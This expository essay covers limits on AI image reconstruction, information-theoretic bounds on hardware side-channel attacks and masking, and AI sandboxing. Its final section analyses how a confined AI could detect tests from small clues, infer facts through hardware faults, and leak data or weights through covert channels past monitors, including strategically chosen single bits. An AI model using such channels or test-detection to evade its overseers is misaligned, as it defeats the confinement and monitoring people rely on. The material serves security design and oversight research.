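The network that restored the digits perfectly has a weakness too. Suppose two images are a distance D apart, their readings are only δ apart, and a method recovers each image to within an error η. The two outputs must then differ by at least D − 2η, so a change of δ in the reading changes the output by at least

(D − 2η)/δ

times as much. With D = 10, η = 1 and δ = 0.2, the factor is 40. Greater accuracy makes η smaller and raises the factor. The only way to lower it for the same pair of images is to accept a larger error.

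Vegard Antun and colleagues demonstrated such instabilities in 2020, when networks were starting to outperform older reconstruction methods. They found that almost undetectable changes to an image or its measurements could cause severe artifacts in the reconstruction. Some networks also failed to show small structures that the researchers had added to the original image. Giving a network more measurements sometimes made its images worse.

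In the same year, Gottschling, Antun and Adcock (2020) offered a mathematical explanation for the instabilities in *The troublesome kernel*. They proved that the instabilities are typically not rare and can occur with completely random noise, without a deliberately designed disturbance. They also showed how outperforming the best sparsity-based methods can make a network unstable. Training does not necessarily find the best balance between accuracy and stability, because it may reward a level of accuracy on the training images that the sensor's measurements cannot support in general.

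In more encouraging experiments, Martin Genzel, Jan Macdonald and Maximilian März searched for the most damaging disturbances to several standard networks and compared the results with a classical method whose stability is proven. The networks resisted both random noise and deliberate disturbances. The researchers' recommendations included training with noise, which Iagaru and colleagues observe may reduce accuracy. These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the trade-off between accuracy and stability becomes severe only when very different images have nearly the same reading.

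### Details that a brain scan can miss

Iagaru and colleagues tested for this problem in medical images, using more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI, a public collection of raw scanner data. They simulated an eightfold acceleration by keeping 22 lines at the centre of the measurements and only some of the others. The network was a U-Net, a common design that fastMRI's creators had supplied as a baseline.

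No two of the 16,500 slices in the collection were similar enough to share a reading, but they are a tiny sample of all possible brain scans, so the feasible sets could still be large. Iagaru and colleagues therefore made matching images themselves. They took a detail from one scan, removed the part of it that the sensor would register, and blended the rest into another scan. If the result still looked realistic, it was a second plausible image for almost the same reading.

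They added and removed blood vessels in this way, replaced the central ventricle (a fluid-filled space) with one from another patient, and inserted a cyst near the pineal gland. The U-Net's reconstructions showed none of these changes. If the altered scan had been the true one, the cyst would have been missing from the reconstruction. Iagaru and colleagues also count this as a hallucination, because the picture would show healthy tissue that isn't there.

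One attempt to insert a mass failed because the sensor would have registered too much of it, and removing that part changed the mass's appearance considerably. A network whose output fits the sensor's reading therefore could not invent or hide the original mass. A radiologist can use the same procedure to check whether a network could have invented a particular feature, such as a cyst, provided that the forward model is linear and known.

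The reconstructions also varied very little when the noise changed. In one test with an altered scan, 11 reconstructions made with different noise differed from the first reconstruction by at most 0.0000133 per pixel in the altered region. They differed from the true image there by at least 0.00125 per pixel, more than 90 times as much.

For a broader test, Iagaru and colleagues exchanged the ventricles in 2,000 scans and kept the 1,686 pairs that met their quality checks. The larger of the network's two possible errors was rarely as low as D/2, but was usually of the same order of magnitude. Because each estimate of D came from only two images, the error could exceed D.

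These tests probably overstate the ambiguity of a real scan. Iagaru and colleagues simulated a single receiver coil for simplicity, while hospital scanners have several. Each coil is most sensitive to the part of the body nearest it, and these differences in sensitivity provide some information about the skipped lines.

### New artifacts in hospital scans

Hallucinations have nevertheless appeared with real scanners. Organisers of the 2020 fastMRI challenge found them even in some of the highest-ranked entries. In a clinical study quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, Hakim and colleagues later evaluated a commercial product, Deep Resolve Boost, for brain and nerve imaging. The accelerated images were of good or fair quality in 94.5 per cent of cases, and at least as good as the standard images in 95.7 per cent of sequences. Yet 84.8 per cent of the accelerated sequences contained new artifacts,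 and existing artifacts were more pronounced in 27.3 per cent.

If these percentages refer to the same sequences, at least four in five had new artifacts but no loss of overall quality. The problems were most common in the brainstem and the deep grey matter, and the hippocampus was among the regions with less distinct anatomy. In two patients, new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution three-dimensional images, confirmed that there were no lesions there.

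Some of these artifacts may be visible streaks or distortions that no radiologist would mistake for anatomy, rather than hallucinations in the strict sense, and the shorter scan alone may have caused some of them. The figure of 84.8 per cent is therefore not a rate of misdiagnosis, but it does show that a rating of overall quality can stay high while new errors appear. Lyo and colleagues used such a rating for a product from the same family.

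In *Helpful Hints for Using Deep Learning Image Reconstruction*, written for the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers, Zeller explains that Deep Resolve Boost forces its images to be consistent with the raw data. By the theorem on false details, this check should prevent invented details that would leave a clear trace in the data, but it can't remove those whose effect on the data is within the noise. Deep Resolve Boost also tends to smooth regions that would be very noisy in a conventional image, and Zeller warns that this smoothness can mislead radiologists who trained on conventional images.

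### Sharper satellite images

The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the Earth with pixels 10 metres wide in their sharpest bands. Iagaru and colleagues tested a network that turns each of these pixels into 16 smaller ones, 2.5 metres wide. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step, so it can produce a different image each time.

The researchers pasted details into satellite images as they had done with brain scans. In one image, they replaced intact buildings with damaged ones, and the coarse pixels hardly changed, so no method could determine the buildings' condition from those pixels alone. When they tried to remove a group of houses, the procedure only blurred them, because houses leave a visible trace even in 10-metre pixels. The sharpened image is therefore more trustworthy for counting settlements than for assessing earthquake damage.

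Cutting the images into small squares also made an automatic search possible. The collection's 179 pairs of images gave more than 160,000 squares, each 40 metres wide, and many squares shared a reading with others. In some places a piece of farmland matched the same coarse pixels as the surrounding forest. A person would usually dismiss a small field in the middle of a forest as unlikely, but the search does not take a square's surroundings into account.

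In this test the network's errors came close to the D/2 limit, so another network could do little to improve the guaranteed error on the small squares. Iagaru and colleagues infer that the network kept its errors this low by returning images near the middle of the feasible set and avoiding sharp detail.

### Average errors

One objection is that kernel sizes describe the worst case, while hospitals and mapmakers care about average performance. The two most different images in a feasible set may almost never occur. Iagaru and colleagues made their altered brain scans by hand, so their tests show that a network could miss a cyst but not how often it would.

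However, the average error also has a lower limit. *Average Kernel Sizes* (Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues, 2026) replaces the largest distance between images that share a reading with the average distance. No method can have an average error below half of this average distance, and the best possible method has an average error no larger than the full average distance. The proof of the lower limit follows the argument for two images. The distance between two such images is at most the sum of their distances from the method's answer, and averaging this inequality over all the pairs gives the limit.

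The limits on worst-case error and average error can differ greatly. Suppose nine readings in ten fit only one image, and the tenth fits two equally common images 10 units apart. No method can guarantee an error below 5, but the average error can be as low as 0.5.

Researchers can calculate the new bound before they train a network, provided they can collect or simulate several images for each reading. Rival networks often reach almost the same error on standard tests, perhaps because they are all close to the bound, although similar designs and shared training data might also produce this pattern. A network can score better than the bound on its own training images by memorising them. Gottschling and colleagues prove, under some further assumptions, that such a score can't reliably predict performance on new images, even with a very large data set.

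A network with a low average error can still miss rare details. A cyst 10 pixels across covers at most 100 of the 102,400 pixels in a 320 by 320 scan. If one patient in a thousand has such a cyst, a network that always removes it gets only about one pixel in a million wrong. Iagaru and colleagues therefore measure errors within a chosen region instead of over the whole image. The average is a better guide for a task such as estimating a country's total forest area, where errors in different places can cancel out if they don't all go in the same direction.

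### Several images instead of one

A method could also return several candidate images and show the user where they differ. If it returned every image consistent with the measurements, the true image would always be among them. For the ambiguous digit, the output would include both a 4 and a 9. This would keep the user from mistaking a guess for a measurement, though it would not recover any missing information.

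Iagaru and colleagues use a definition of hallucination that takes this into account. Under it, a method that returns several images hallucinates a detail only if all of them are close to the image with the false detail. In one satellite test, they had to discard 4 of the diffusion model's 11 images before the rest agreed closely enough for their theorem to apply. The disagreement would have been a useful warning to anyone who looked at all 11.

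Some programs summarise the candidates by marking the pixels that vary most between them. This works only if the candidates represent the feasible set fairly. A diffusion model may produce unrealistic images, or it may repeat the same mistake in every image, so that a false detail is shown with high confidence. No general method is yet guaranteed to detect unrealistic outputs.

Rare alternatives are also easy to miss. If one per cent of the images a model generates for a reading contain a tumour, a set of 11 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one, and a 95 per cent chance requires 299 images. It is quicker to paste the tumour into the reconstruction and check whether the result still fits the reading, but this works only for details someone has thought to check.

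## Measured leakage from hardware and bounds on every attacker

A secret key is much simpler to analyze than a brain scan. Nobody can list all the scans that might fit a reading, but a key is a string of bits of known length, and every value is equally likely. Cryptographers can therefore calculate how many measurements any observer needs to identify a key, and compare that number with how many the best attacks on real chips use.

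A chip's power draw and radio emissions depend slightly on the values it is handling. Both are *side channels*, unintended physical or timing effects through which a computation reveals or receives information. Smart cards and other small devices are especially exposed because an attacker may be able to hold one and measure it thousands of times.

### A chip as a noisy channel

*Towards Security Limits in Side-Channel Attacks* (Standaert, Peeters and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes the information that measurements contain from an attacker's success in using it to recover a key. In the paper's example, a chip's power use reveals how many of the eight bits in a secret byte are ones. The byte has 256 possible values, but the number of ones has only nine, from 0 to 8. Even with no noise and the best possible analysis, one measurement raises the chance of guessing the byte only from 1 in 256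 to 9 in 256, or 3.5 per cent. To learn more, an attacker has to measure the chip again while it combines the same key with different data.

The standard model of such a measurement is

y = f(t ⊕ k) + e

Here k is the secret part of the key, usually one byte, and t is a byte of text that the attacker knows. The symbol ⊕ means adding two numbers bit by bit without carrying. The function f describes how the result affects power use, and e is noise. The key stays the same between measurements, while the text and noise change.

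### The minimum number of measurements

De Chérisey, Guilley and colleagues (2019), in *Best Information is Most Successful*, derive a lower limit on the number of measurements, q, that an attacker needs. By Fano's inequality, a given success rate requires a certain number of bits about the key. If the noise is Gaussian, Shannon's capacity limits the bits that each measurement can deliver. Dividing one by the other gives

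q ≥ [n − (1 − P) log₂(2ⁿ − 1) − H₂(P)] / [½ log₂(1 + SNR)]

where n is the number of bits in the key part and P is the probability of guessing it correctly. The term H₂(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right.

For an 8-bit key part and a success rate of 95 per cent, the numerator is 7.31 bits. At an SNR of 0.01, each measurement gives at most 0.0072 bits, so the attacker needs at least 1,019 measurements. At an SNR of 0.0001, the minimum is about 101,400. For a success rate of 50 per cent, the attacker still needs at least 419 measurements at an SNR of 0.01.

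These figures apply to every decision rule, including rules nobody has invented yet, and to an attacker who knows exactly how the chip leaks. De Chérisey and colleagues point out that designers do not know how people will attack their devices. Designers do not need to know this to use a bound of this kind, as long as the model of the leakage is right.

The bound is only a minimum, and a real attacker may need many more measurements. One reason is that the formula treats each measurement as adding as much new information as the first, although all of them together cannot reveal more than the 8 bits in the key part. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026), which applies similar mathematics to network traffic, likewise warns that Fano's inequality limits even the best classifier but does not predict how well a real attack will do.

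To correct for this, de Chérisey and colleagues simulated how the total information levels off and fitted a curve to the results. The fitted formula gives about 1,530 measurements in the first example instead of 1,019. It is an empirical estimate, not a theorem, but it came close in a test with an SNR of 0.00001. It predicted 1.3 million measurements for a 90 per cent success rate, and the best possible attack needed about 1.5 million.

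They also compared the estimate with results from the DPA Contest, a public competition that began in 2008. Competitors tried to recover a 56-bit key from as few recordings of a chip's power use as possible. The cipher uses the key in eight parts, and the estimates for recovering each part with 99 per cent success ranged from 107 to 243 recordings. A simple statistical attack needed 190 to 450 recordings, or 1.2 to 2.3 times the estimate for each part. Two competitors who relied on the same stage of the computation recovered the whole key from 267 and 272 recordings. The estimate for the hardest part was 243, so a better analysis of that stage alone could have reduced their totals only slightly.

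### Replacing measurements with computation

The bound applies to an attacker who gets only one guess at that part of the key. An attacker who can check guesses on a computer may need fewer measurements. For this case, de Chérisey and colleagues prove that if H bits of uncertainty remain, the average number of guesses is at least 2^H/2.718.

For a 16-byte key, with an SNR of 1/8 and 40 measurements per byte, at least 4.6 bits of uncertainty remain per byte, or about 74 bits for the whole key. A search therefore takes at least 5 × 10²¹ guesses on average. At a trillion guesses per second, that is at least about 170 years, but with 60 measurements per byte the minimum falls to 35 seconds. For 40 measurements, the paper gives a lower minimum of 1.6 × 10¹⁵ guesses because it applies the inequality to each byte and multiplies the results, which is valid but weaker.

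More computation can therefore replace some measurements, but each missing bit doubles the search. Computing a thousand times faster makes up for only about ten missing bits, and eight more measurements of each byte can provide slightly more than ten.

### Masking

Designers can make measurements less informative by adding noise, but this is expensive. In *Evaluating and Designing Against Side-Channel Leakage*, Standaert (2021) estimates that doubling the cost of such protection only doubles the security. The main alternative is *masking*, which splits each secret value y into d random shares:

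y = y₁ ⊕ y₂ ⊕ … ⊕ y_d

The chip splits y into d shares, picking all but one at random and setting the last so that they add up to y. Any d − 1 of the shares reveal nothing about y, like a message encrypted with a one-time pad. The chip computes on the shares separately and picks new ones for each run, so an attacker needs information about every share from the same run to learn anything about y.

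Suppose the secret is a single bit, and one noisy measurement lets an attacker guess a share of it correctly 55 per cent of the time. With two shares, the attacker guesses both and adds them. The result is right if both guesses are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5 per cent. Each further share cuts the attacker's advantage over a coin toss by a factor of ten, and the number of measurements needed grows with the inverse square of that advantage.

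| Shares | Probability that one combined guess is right | Measurements for 99 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | about 540 |
| 2 | 50.5% | about 54,000 |
| 3 | 50.05% | about 5.4 million |
| 4 | 50.005% | about 540 million |

The number of measurements the attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of shares, but only if each share is noisy enough. If the attacker could guess each share correctly 99 per cent of the time, combining one guess for each of four shares would still give the right bit 96 per cent of the time.

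The overhead of masking grows much more slowly, roughly with the square of the number of shares. To multiply two masked numbers, the chip must multiply every share of one by every share of the other, which takes nine products for three shares. Standaert suggests industry uses two to four shares.

Proving that masking works this well on a real cipher took more than two decades. *A Nearly Tight Proof of Duc et al.'s Conjectured Security Bound* (Masure, Rioul and Standaert, 2022) showed that the minimum number of measurements an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the product of the amounts of information the shares leak. If each share leaks a hundredth of a bit, adding a share multiplies the minimum by about a hundred. For AES, the most widely used cipher, *Removing the Field Size Loss from Duc et al.'s Conjectured Bound* later improved the best earlier bounds by a factor of 256.

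Those results concern a single masked value. Masure and Staandaert (2023), in *Prouff and Rivain’s Formal Security Proof of Masking, Revisited*, extended the approach to a cipher's whole computation. Their bound gives useful guarantees with a reasonable amount of noise and a reasonable number of shares. However, they assume that the chip leaks nothing while it re-randomises the shares between steps, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Cases with little noise remained poorly understood until *A Decomposition Approach for Evaluating Security of Masking* (2025) gave tight bounds on the attacker's success rate.

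### How close the best attacker comes

*Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares a bound of this kind with the best possible attack on a simulated chip. The chip splits each secret byte into two shares and leaks the total number of ones in both, with a noise variance of 3. Under the bound, any attacker needs at least 720 measurements to succeed 95 per cent of the time. The optimal attacker, who knows the leakage and the noise exactly, needed about 800, so no method could reduce that number by more than about a tenth.

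For the same chip, the 2019 bound shows only that an attacker needs at least 12 measurements. That is correct, but the bound counts everything an attacker could learn about the signal, including the random shares. The shares are new each time, so the total grows with every measurement, although most of it has nothing to do with the key. Cheng and colleagues count only the information about the secret value, which can never exceed 8 bits. They had to estimate it by simulation, using a million random draws.

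Mutual information can also give a loose bound when there is no masking. For the noiseless chip that reveals the number of ones in a byte, a measurement delivers 2.54 bits on average. Fano's inequality then gives an upper bound of 44 per cent on the success rate, although the true maximum is 3.5 per cent. *Maximal Leakage of Masked Implementations Using Mrs. Gerber's Lemma for Min-Entropy* (Béguinot, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a different measure of information, maximal leakage, for which the inequality becomes an exact equation. If the maximal leakage is L and the key part has M possible values, the best attacker succeeds with probability 2^L/M. For the noiseless chip, L is log₂ 9 and M is 256, so the probability is 9/256, the true maximum of 3.5 per cent. The paper also derives bounds for masking with any number of shares.

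### Perceived information

An attacker rarely knows exactly how a chip leaks. Someone who works from an imperfect model extracts less than the measurements contain, and *perceived information* measures how much:

PI = H(Y) + average of log₂ m(y | l)

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the secret value, l is a measurement, and m(y | l) is the probability that the attacker's model assigns to the true value y given l. If the model's probabilities are all correct, the formula gives the mutual information. Otherwise the result is lower by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is never negative.

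Suppose a sensor reports a secret bit correctly 75 per cent of the time, so the mutual information is 0.19 bits per reading.

| Accuracy the attacker assumes | Perceived information per reading |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.12 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 95% | −0.14 bits |

The cautious attacker wastes about a third of the information. The overconfident one gets a negative figure, which means the model's probabilities are worse than always answering 50 per cent. Studying the sensor can raise either attacker's figure to 0.19 bits, but no amount of skill can raise it further.

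Nobody knows the true probabilities for a real chip, "not even the chip manufacturer", according to *What is Perceived Information?*, a tutorial from CESCA Lab at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Chips from the same batch also differ slightly, so a model learned on one may fit another less well. Evaluators therefore try to bound the mutual information with two estimates. The lower one is perceived information. The upper one, hypothetical information, is what an attacker could extract if the chip exactly matched the evaluator's model. With a suitable model based on the observed frequencies, the average hypothetical information is never below the mutual information. Standaert reports that the two estimates move closer together as the evaluator takes more measurements.

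Such estimates can still be wrong. The tutorial's author spent about 70 hours calculating hypothetical information for one set of 10,000 recordings. At some moments in the recordings, the lower estimate was slightly above the upper one, and the author could not explain why.

### What machine learning has changed

Prouff, Strullu and colleagues (2018) explain in *Study of Deep Learning Techniques for Side-Channel Analysis* that several national and private certification schemes now test devices against the strongest attacker, who may first study how the device's behaviour depends on the secret. The older way to model this dependence assumes that the measurements follow a bell curve for each secret value. It works badly when they don't, which is common with masked chips. A neural network can learn other distributions from examples.

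It was at first unclear whether this kind of training made sense. Networks are usually judged by their accuracy, or how often their top guess is right. Accuracy corresponds to success with a single measurement, whereas an attacker combines many. An attacker using a network that is barely better than chance on each measurement may still find the key after thousands of them.

Masure, Dumas and Prouff (2019), in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning for Side-Channel Analysis*, resolved much of this doubt. They proved that, given enough data, training a network with the most common method amounts to maximising its perceived information, which therefore approaches the mutual information from below, as closely as the network's design allows. They also found that masking still worked against these networks in simulations and on recordings from real devices.

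It is harder to say how much of the gap machine learning has closed. In a simulation, researchers can compare a network with the true mutual information, but on a real chip they have only the two estimates. In one case study on a real device, Standaert found that estimates based on simple bell curves were close to those based on the full observed frequencies, so a more elaborate model would probably have added little. That study looked at one moment in each recording. Combining many moments is much harder because the number of measurements needed to learn the probabilities grows very quickly. Neural networks probably offer the largest gains in such cases, where evaluators are also least sure how much information remains.

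### Effects outside the model

The winner of the DPA Contest needed only 45 recordings on average to recover the whole key, fewer than half the 107 estimated for the easiest part of the key alone. The estimate was for an attacker who uses only the most informative of the 20,003 samples in each recording, but the winner combined three samples from the first stage of the computation with three from the last. Using even two samples from the first stage lowers the estimate for one part of the key from 112 recordings to 73. A designer who relied on the one-sample estimate would have greatly overestimated how many recordings an attacker needs.

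The noise may also be less random than the model assumes. Standaert and colleagues count as noise the activity of other parts of the chip and the errors in the attacker's own model. Both can shrink as the attacker learns more. Another competitor in the contest used the parts of the key already found to help recover the rest, and needed 134 recordings. Once part of a key is known, the power use that depends on it becomes predictable and no longer hides the rest. Better reasoning can therefore raise the SNR of existing recordings. Standaert and colleagues add that real noise may not be Gaussian, and that an attacker with a more accurate noise model could do better. A safe bound therefore has to count as noise only what no attacker could predict.

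Masking also assumes that each share leaks separately. Circuits can violate this assumption through glitches, which are brief unwanted signal changes before a calculation settles. A single glitch can depend on several shares at once. The proof for separate shares then no longer applies, however many shares there are.

Researchers had accepted that leaked information falls in inverse proportion to the Kth power of the noise power, where K is the lowest power of the signal whose average depends on the secret. In *Cumulant Expansion of Mutual Information for Quantifying Leakage of a Protected Secret*, Rioul, Cheng and Guilley (2021) found a flaw in the derivation of this rule. They proved the rule for K from 3 to 6 but found that it can fail at K = 8, where the information may fall only with the seventh power. Designers rarely use such strong protection, so the practical effect is small.

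Testing a chip doesn't fully solve these problems. If a test attack fails, the measurements may contain too little information, or the tester's model may be poor. Standaert warns that a poor model gives a "false sense of security". The two estimates of mutual information help distinguish these cases, but only for the quantity the tester recorded. A bound based on a chip's power use does not cover its radio emissions, its sound or the time it takes to respond.

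Protective measures have the same gap. *Mutual Information Minimization for Side-Channel Attack Resistance via Optimal Noise Injection* (2025) describes how to divide a fixed amount of artificial noise among several leaking signals so that an attacker learns as little as possible, but a signal the designer has not identified gets no noise.

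## What a sandboxed AI could learn and send

A sandbox has to control both what a program can learn about the outside world and what it can send out. Security engineers generally expect some leakage, because a running computer affects its surroundings in many ways that an observer can measure. In *Side-channels*, a short forum post, the AI researcher davidad accepts this for information going out but argues that a designer can stop unintended information from coming in.

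Someone outside the computer can choose what to measure, using any instrument they can bring near it, as attackers do when they record a chip's power use. A program inside has no instruments and receives only the numbers its designer chooses to supply.

### Keeping a program ignorant

davidad treats the program as a mathematical function. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, whatever the year or the country in which it runs. Its results can therefore depend on the outside world only through its inputs. By the data processing inequality, if the inputs contain no information about that world, neither does anything the program works out from them, however intelligent it is.

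The argument needs uninformative inputs and a deterministic computation. Davidad proposes a demanding test for the inputs, which should be just as likely in a universe where atoms follow different laws and the AI's makers are octopus-like minds made of organosilicon as in ours. Such inputs give the AI no evidence about which possible world it is in. To keep the computation deterministic, the sandbox must withhold clocks, network access and random numbers, and the computer needs error-correcting memory.

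A program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself comes close to passing the test. Its games all follow from the rules and the training code, so a billion games contain no more information about the outside world than those do. The rules may reveal a little, since somebody chose a board of 19 by 19 lines. davidad's more useful but riskier example is a program trained on randomly shaped objects in a simulator of Newtonian mechanics. It would learn roughly how solid things collide in our world, but nothing about viruses or people.

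Keeping a program this ignorant limits what it can do. A program meant to find new medicines, for example, needs data about biology, and those data would be very unlikely in the octopus universe. The designer can still try to withhold particular facts, such as by supplying chemistry but no psychology. The argument then works only if the program can infer nothing about psychology from the chemistry data, which someone has to check.

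### Rounding and hardware faults

One reader of the post objected that real computers round numbers in ways that depend on the processor's design and how it divides up a long sum. A program could therefore learn something about its own computer without any clock or randomness. davidad replied that binary numbers and the usual way of storing fractions are natural choices that alien engineers might also make, and that a sandbox should filter out details that differ between manufacturers. The reader answered that each small design decision still adds a few bits of information.

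This objection shows that the hardware's rounding rules are a hidden input. They are part of the function that the program computes, so the designer has to count them. The rules contain no information about viruses, so davidad's main claim still holds. They matter more to a designer who worries that the program might look for weaknesses in its own sandbox. Nobody knows how many bits of information about the computer the program would need to do that.

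Another reader objected that no computer calculates perfectly. Cosmic rays occasionally change a bit in memory, and other faults depend on heat or on flaws in the processor. davidad cites a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours in large computing clusters. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took roughly one to three million device-hours, so the expected number of faults was between 0.0002 and 0.06. At the same rates, a larger run of 100,000 devices for 100 days would have an expected number between about 0.05 and 5.

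Even five such faults would reveal almost nothing about the outside world. Cosmic rays are more frequent at high altitude, so the number of faults provides a little information about altitude, but a handful would hardly be enough to distinguish a mountain from a beach. An algorithm also can't extract information about life on Earth that the faults don't contain.

The reply is weaker for faults that follow a pattern. If a fault varied consistently with timing or with what other programs were doing, it would give the sandboxed program an input that the designer had not planned, and the program might average many faint effects to detect it. Hardware flaws have already allowed sandboxed code to read data from elsewhere in the same computer. davidad answers that such attacks rely on clocks and similar features, which the sandbox removes. The objector suspects that an unknown flaw could act as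 a crude clock, and says that one exploitable bug would be enough.

davidad concedes that engineering is never free of faults, but is "prepared to bet the farm" that a careful laboratory could keep a specialised AI from learning any virology in this way. The bet is a reasonable one for virology, because a crude clock contains no facts about viruses. It would be much less safe if the same computer also held a database of viruses.

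Few systems meet the requirements. According to davidad, popular sandbox products do not make programs fully deterministic. Blockchain programs are deterministic, because every computer has to reach the same result. Machine learning is harder to make deterministic, because thousands of processors work at once and must combine their results in a fixed order. davidad expects that fixing the order will not noticeably slow the computation if developers plan for it, but does not think it will happen by default.

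### A model that has read human text

A language model fails the test for uninformative inputs before it enters a sandbox. Its training text describes human history, science and computers in detail, and almost none of that text would be likely in the octopus universe. At about 1.5 bits per letter, 10 trillion letters of English contain about 15 trillion bits. Even a perfectly deterministic sandbox cannot remove the prior the model learned from its training text.

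Because the model already contains so much information, it often needs very little more to settle a particular question. A yes-or-no question takes at most one bit. Identifying a day of the year takes 8.5 bits, one country out of 200 takes 7.6, and one person out of eight billion takes 33. A Go program couldn't use the same 33 bits to identify a person, because it has no information about people. A user who gives the model one page of 3,000 letters supplies about 4,500 bits, so the designer can't rely on information being scarce.

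Several weak clues can also be enough for a model to infer that it is probably in a test. Suppose it assigns equal probability to being in a test and being in real use, then detects three independent details, each four times as likely in a test. The odds that it is in a test become 64 to 1, a probability of about 98.5 per cent. One such detail might be a file that is slightly too tidy. The people who prepared the test could overlook it, because to catch every such detail they would have to know all the ways their files differ from real ones.

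An AI can still learn something about a subject that has been removed from its training text, because other texts contain traces of it. A collection with no virology papers may still include news about epidemics, instructions for storing vaccines and hospital rules on isolating patients. How much a very capable reasoner could reconstruct from such traces is an open question, and the amount probably varies a lot by subject.

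A rich prior doesn't help with facts unconnected to the training text. If someone generates a random 128-bit password after training, the model has all 128 bits of uncertainty about it, like any other reasoner. Restricting the model's inputs still protects such a secret.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The study of outward flow goes back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which considers a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program. The *confinement problem* is how to let the program do its work without passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson observes that leaks are harder to complain about than wrong answers because they usually leave no evidence.

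The bill for the service shows why the problem is difficult. The service's owner has to receive a copy, so the program could hide data in the amount. If the bill can be anything from £100.00 to £199.99, there are 10,000 possible amounts, and the choice can carry up to 13.3 bits. Rounding bills to whole pounds reduces this to 6.6 bits. To remove the leak completely, Lampson suggests that the customer work out the bill from published prices, leaving the service only the right to reject the job. The service must then decide whether to reject the job before the program sees the data, or that decision could carry a bit too.

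Lampson writes that forbidding a program to call any other program would be enough to confine it. This simple rule is impractical because nearly every useful program relies on the operating system, whose ordinary services can carry information. The customer therefore has to trust the operating system to block every leak. Lampson writes that the number of possible channels is "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and doubts that any rigorous method could identify all of them in even a moderately complex system.

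Once someone has identified a channel, the operating system can control what the program does to it, for example by slowing the program down. Where this takes too many resources, Lampson's alternative is to limit the channel's capacity and accept some leakage.

Noise alone does not close a channel. Lampson points out that if the program has any effect on something the receiver can observe, a suitable code will get a message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly. A designer should therefore assume that a capable program will choose such a code and use most of the channel's capacity.

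### The Orange Book's thresholds

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense had to decide how much leakage it could tolerate in computers that held classified information. Its criteria for trusted computers, known as the Orange Book, were first published on 15 August 1983, according to the National Computer Security Center. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, gives figures for covert channels, which are paths not meant for communication that a program can still use to send information. The section uses "bandwidth" to mean capacity.

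Under the guideline, a rate above 100 bits per second is high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. A rate below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings, since reducing it further could make the computer much slower for everyone. Where possible, the system should also be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

These thresholds are judgements about cost and risk, and the first depends on the equipment of 1983. The table shows what each rate allows if the sender uses the full capacity.

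| Rate | Sent in a year | Time to send a 128-bit key | Time to send a terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits per second | 0.4 megabytes | 21 minutes | 2.5 million years |
| 1 bit per second | 4 megabytes | 2 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 100 bits per second | 400 megabytes | 1.3 seconds | 2,500 years |

An AI model with a trillion parameters of one byte each takes up a terabyte. A limit of 1 bit per second makes smuggling out such a model hopeless, but it hardly hinders sending a short message. A hundred words of English contain about 750 bits, which take twelve and a half minutes to send. A year at that rate allows four megabytes, enough for about 7,000 pages of well-compressed English text.

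### When a single bit does the damage

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that limiting the number of bits a program can leak does not necessarily limit the harm. Suppose a lender's program holds a megabyte of records about a customer and can leak one bit to its owner through a covert channel. A faulty program would probably leak a meaningless fragment. But if the program and its owner both reason strategically, each can work out, without communicating, which fact would be the most damaging, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. The program can then use the single bit to send the answer.

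Schroeder de Witt does not dispute the limit on information. When the harm is spread over many bits, as with a stolen database or a stolen model, limiting the channel's capacity also limits the harm. When the harm depends on one fact, the designer must show that the sender isn't strategic, that the sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same question, or that the channel carries too little information to resolve the uncertainty about the fact. Two copies of the same AI model would share a lot of knowledge, so the second condition looks hard to show for them.

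The remaining option is strict but sometimes feasible. If one per cent of customers have a certain disease, the uncertainty about any one of them is only 0.08 bits. The designer has to consider the total leakage, which is the capacity multiplied by the time. A channel with a capacity of 0.01 bits per second can deliver at most 0.6 bits in a minute, and anyone using them to answer an evenly balanced yes-or-no question must be wrong at least 8 per cent of the time. In an hour the same channel could deliver 36 bits. Ending a session early can therefore protect a small secret just as effectively as lowering the rate.

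Better AI could also help the people who monitor these systems. Schroeder de Witt argues that a more capable monitor mainly gets better at detecting channels and reducing their capacity, while more capable agents get better at choosing what to send through the capacity that remains. This argument is plausible but isn't based on measurements. It also leaves out the information that reaches the program, where the designer has the advantage. A program can't leak a fact that its inputs don't contain, so withholding the customer's loan history would protect it even if nothing limited what the program could send.

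### A radio that nobody designed

All these calculations assume that the designer knows which channels exist. In *The Evolved Radio* (2002), Bird and Layzell describe a circuit that acquired a sensor nobody had planned. A computer connected ten transistors in many different ways, tested each circuit and bred new ones from the most successful. The goal was a circuit that oscillated steadily 25,000 times a second. The scoring formula also rewarded any strong output, even noise, because oscillation was too unlikely to arise by chance.

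Half of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably when the researchers examined them. They appear to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The signals stayed steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The evolutionary process had built a radio receiver from parts that included the circuit board.

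The circuits came to depend on other things in the room as well. Some stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while connected to the instrument measuring them. The researchers also simulated one of the oscillators with all the stray electrical effects they expected, but the simulated version did not work.

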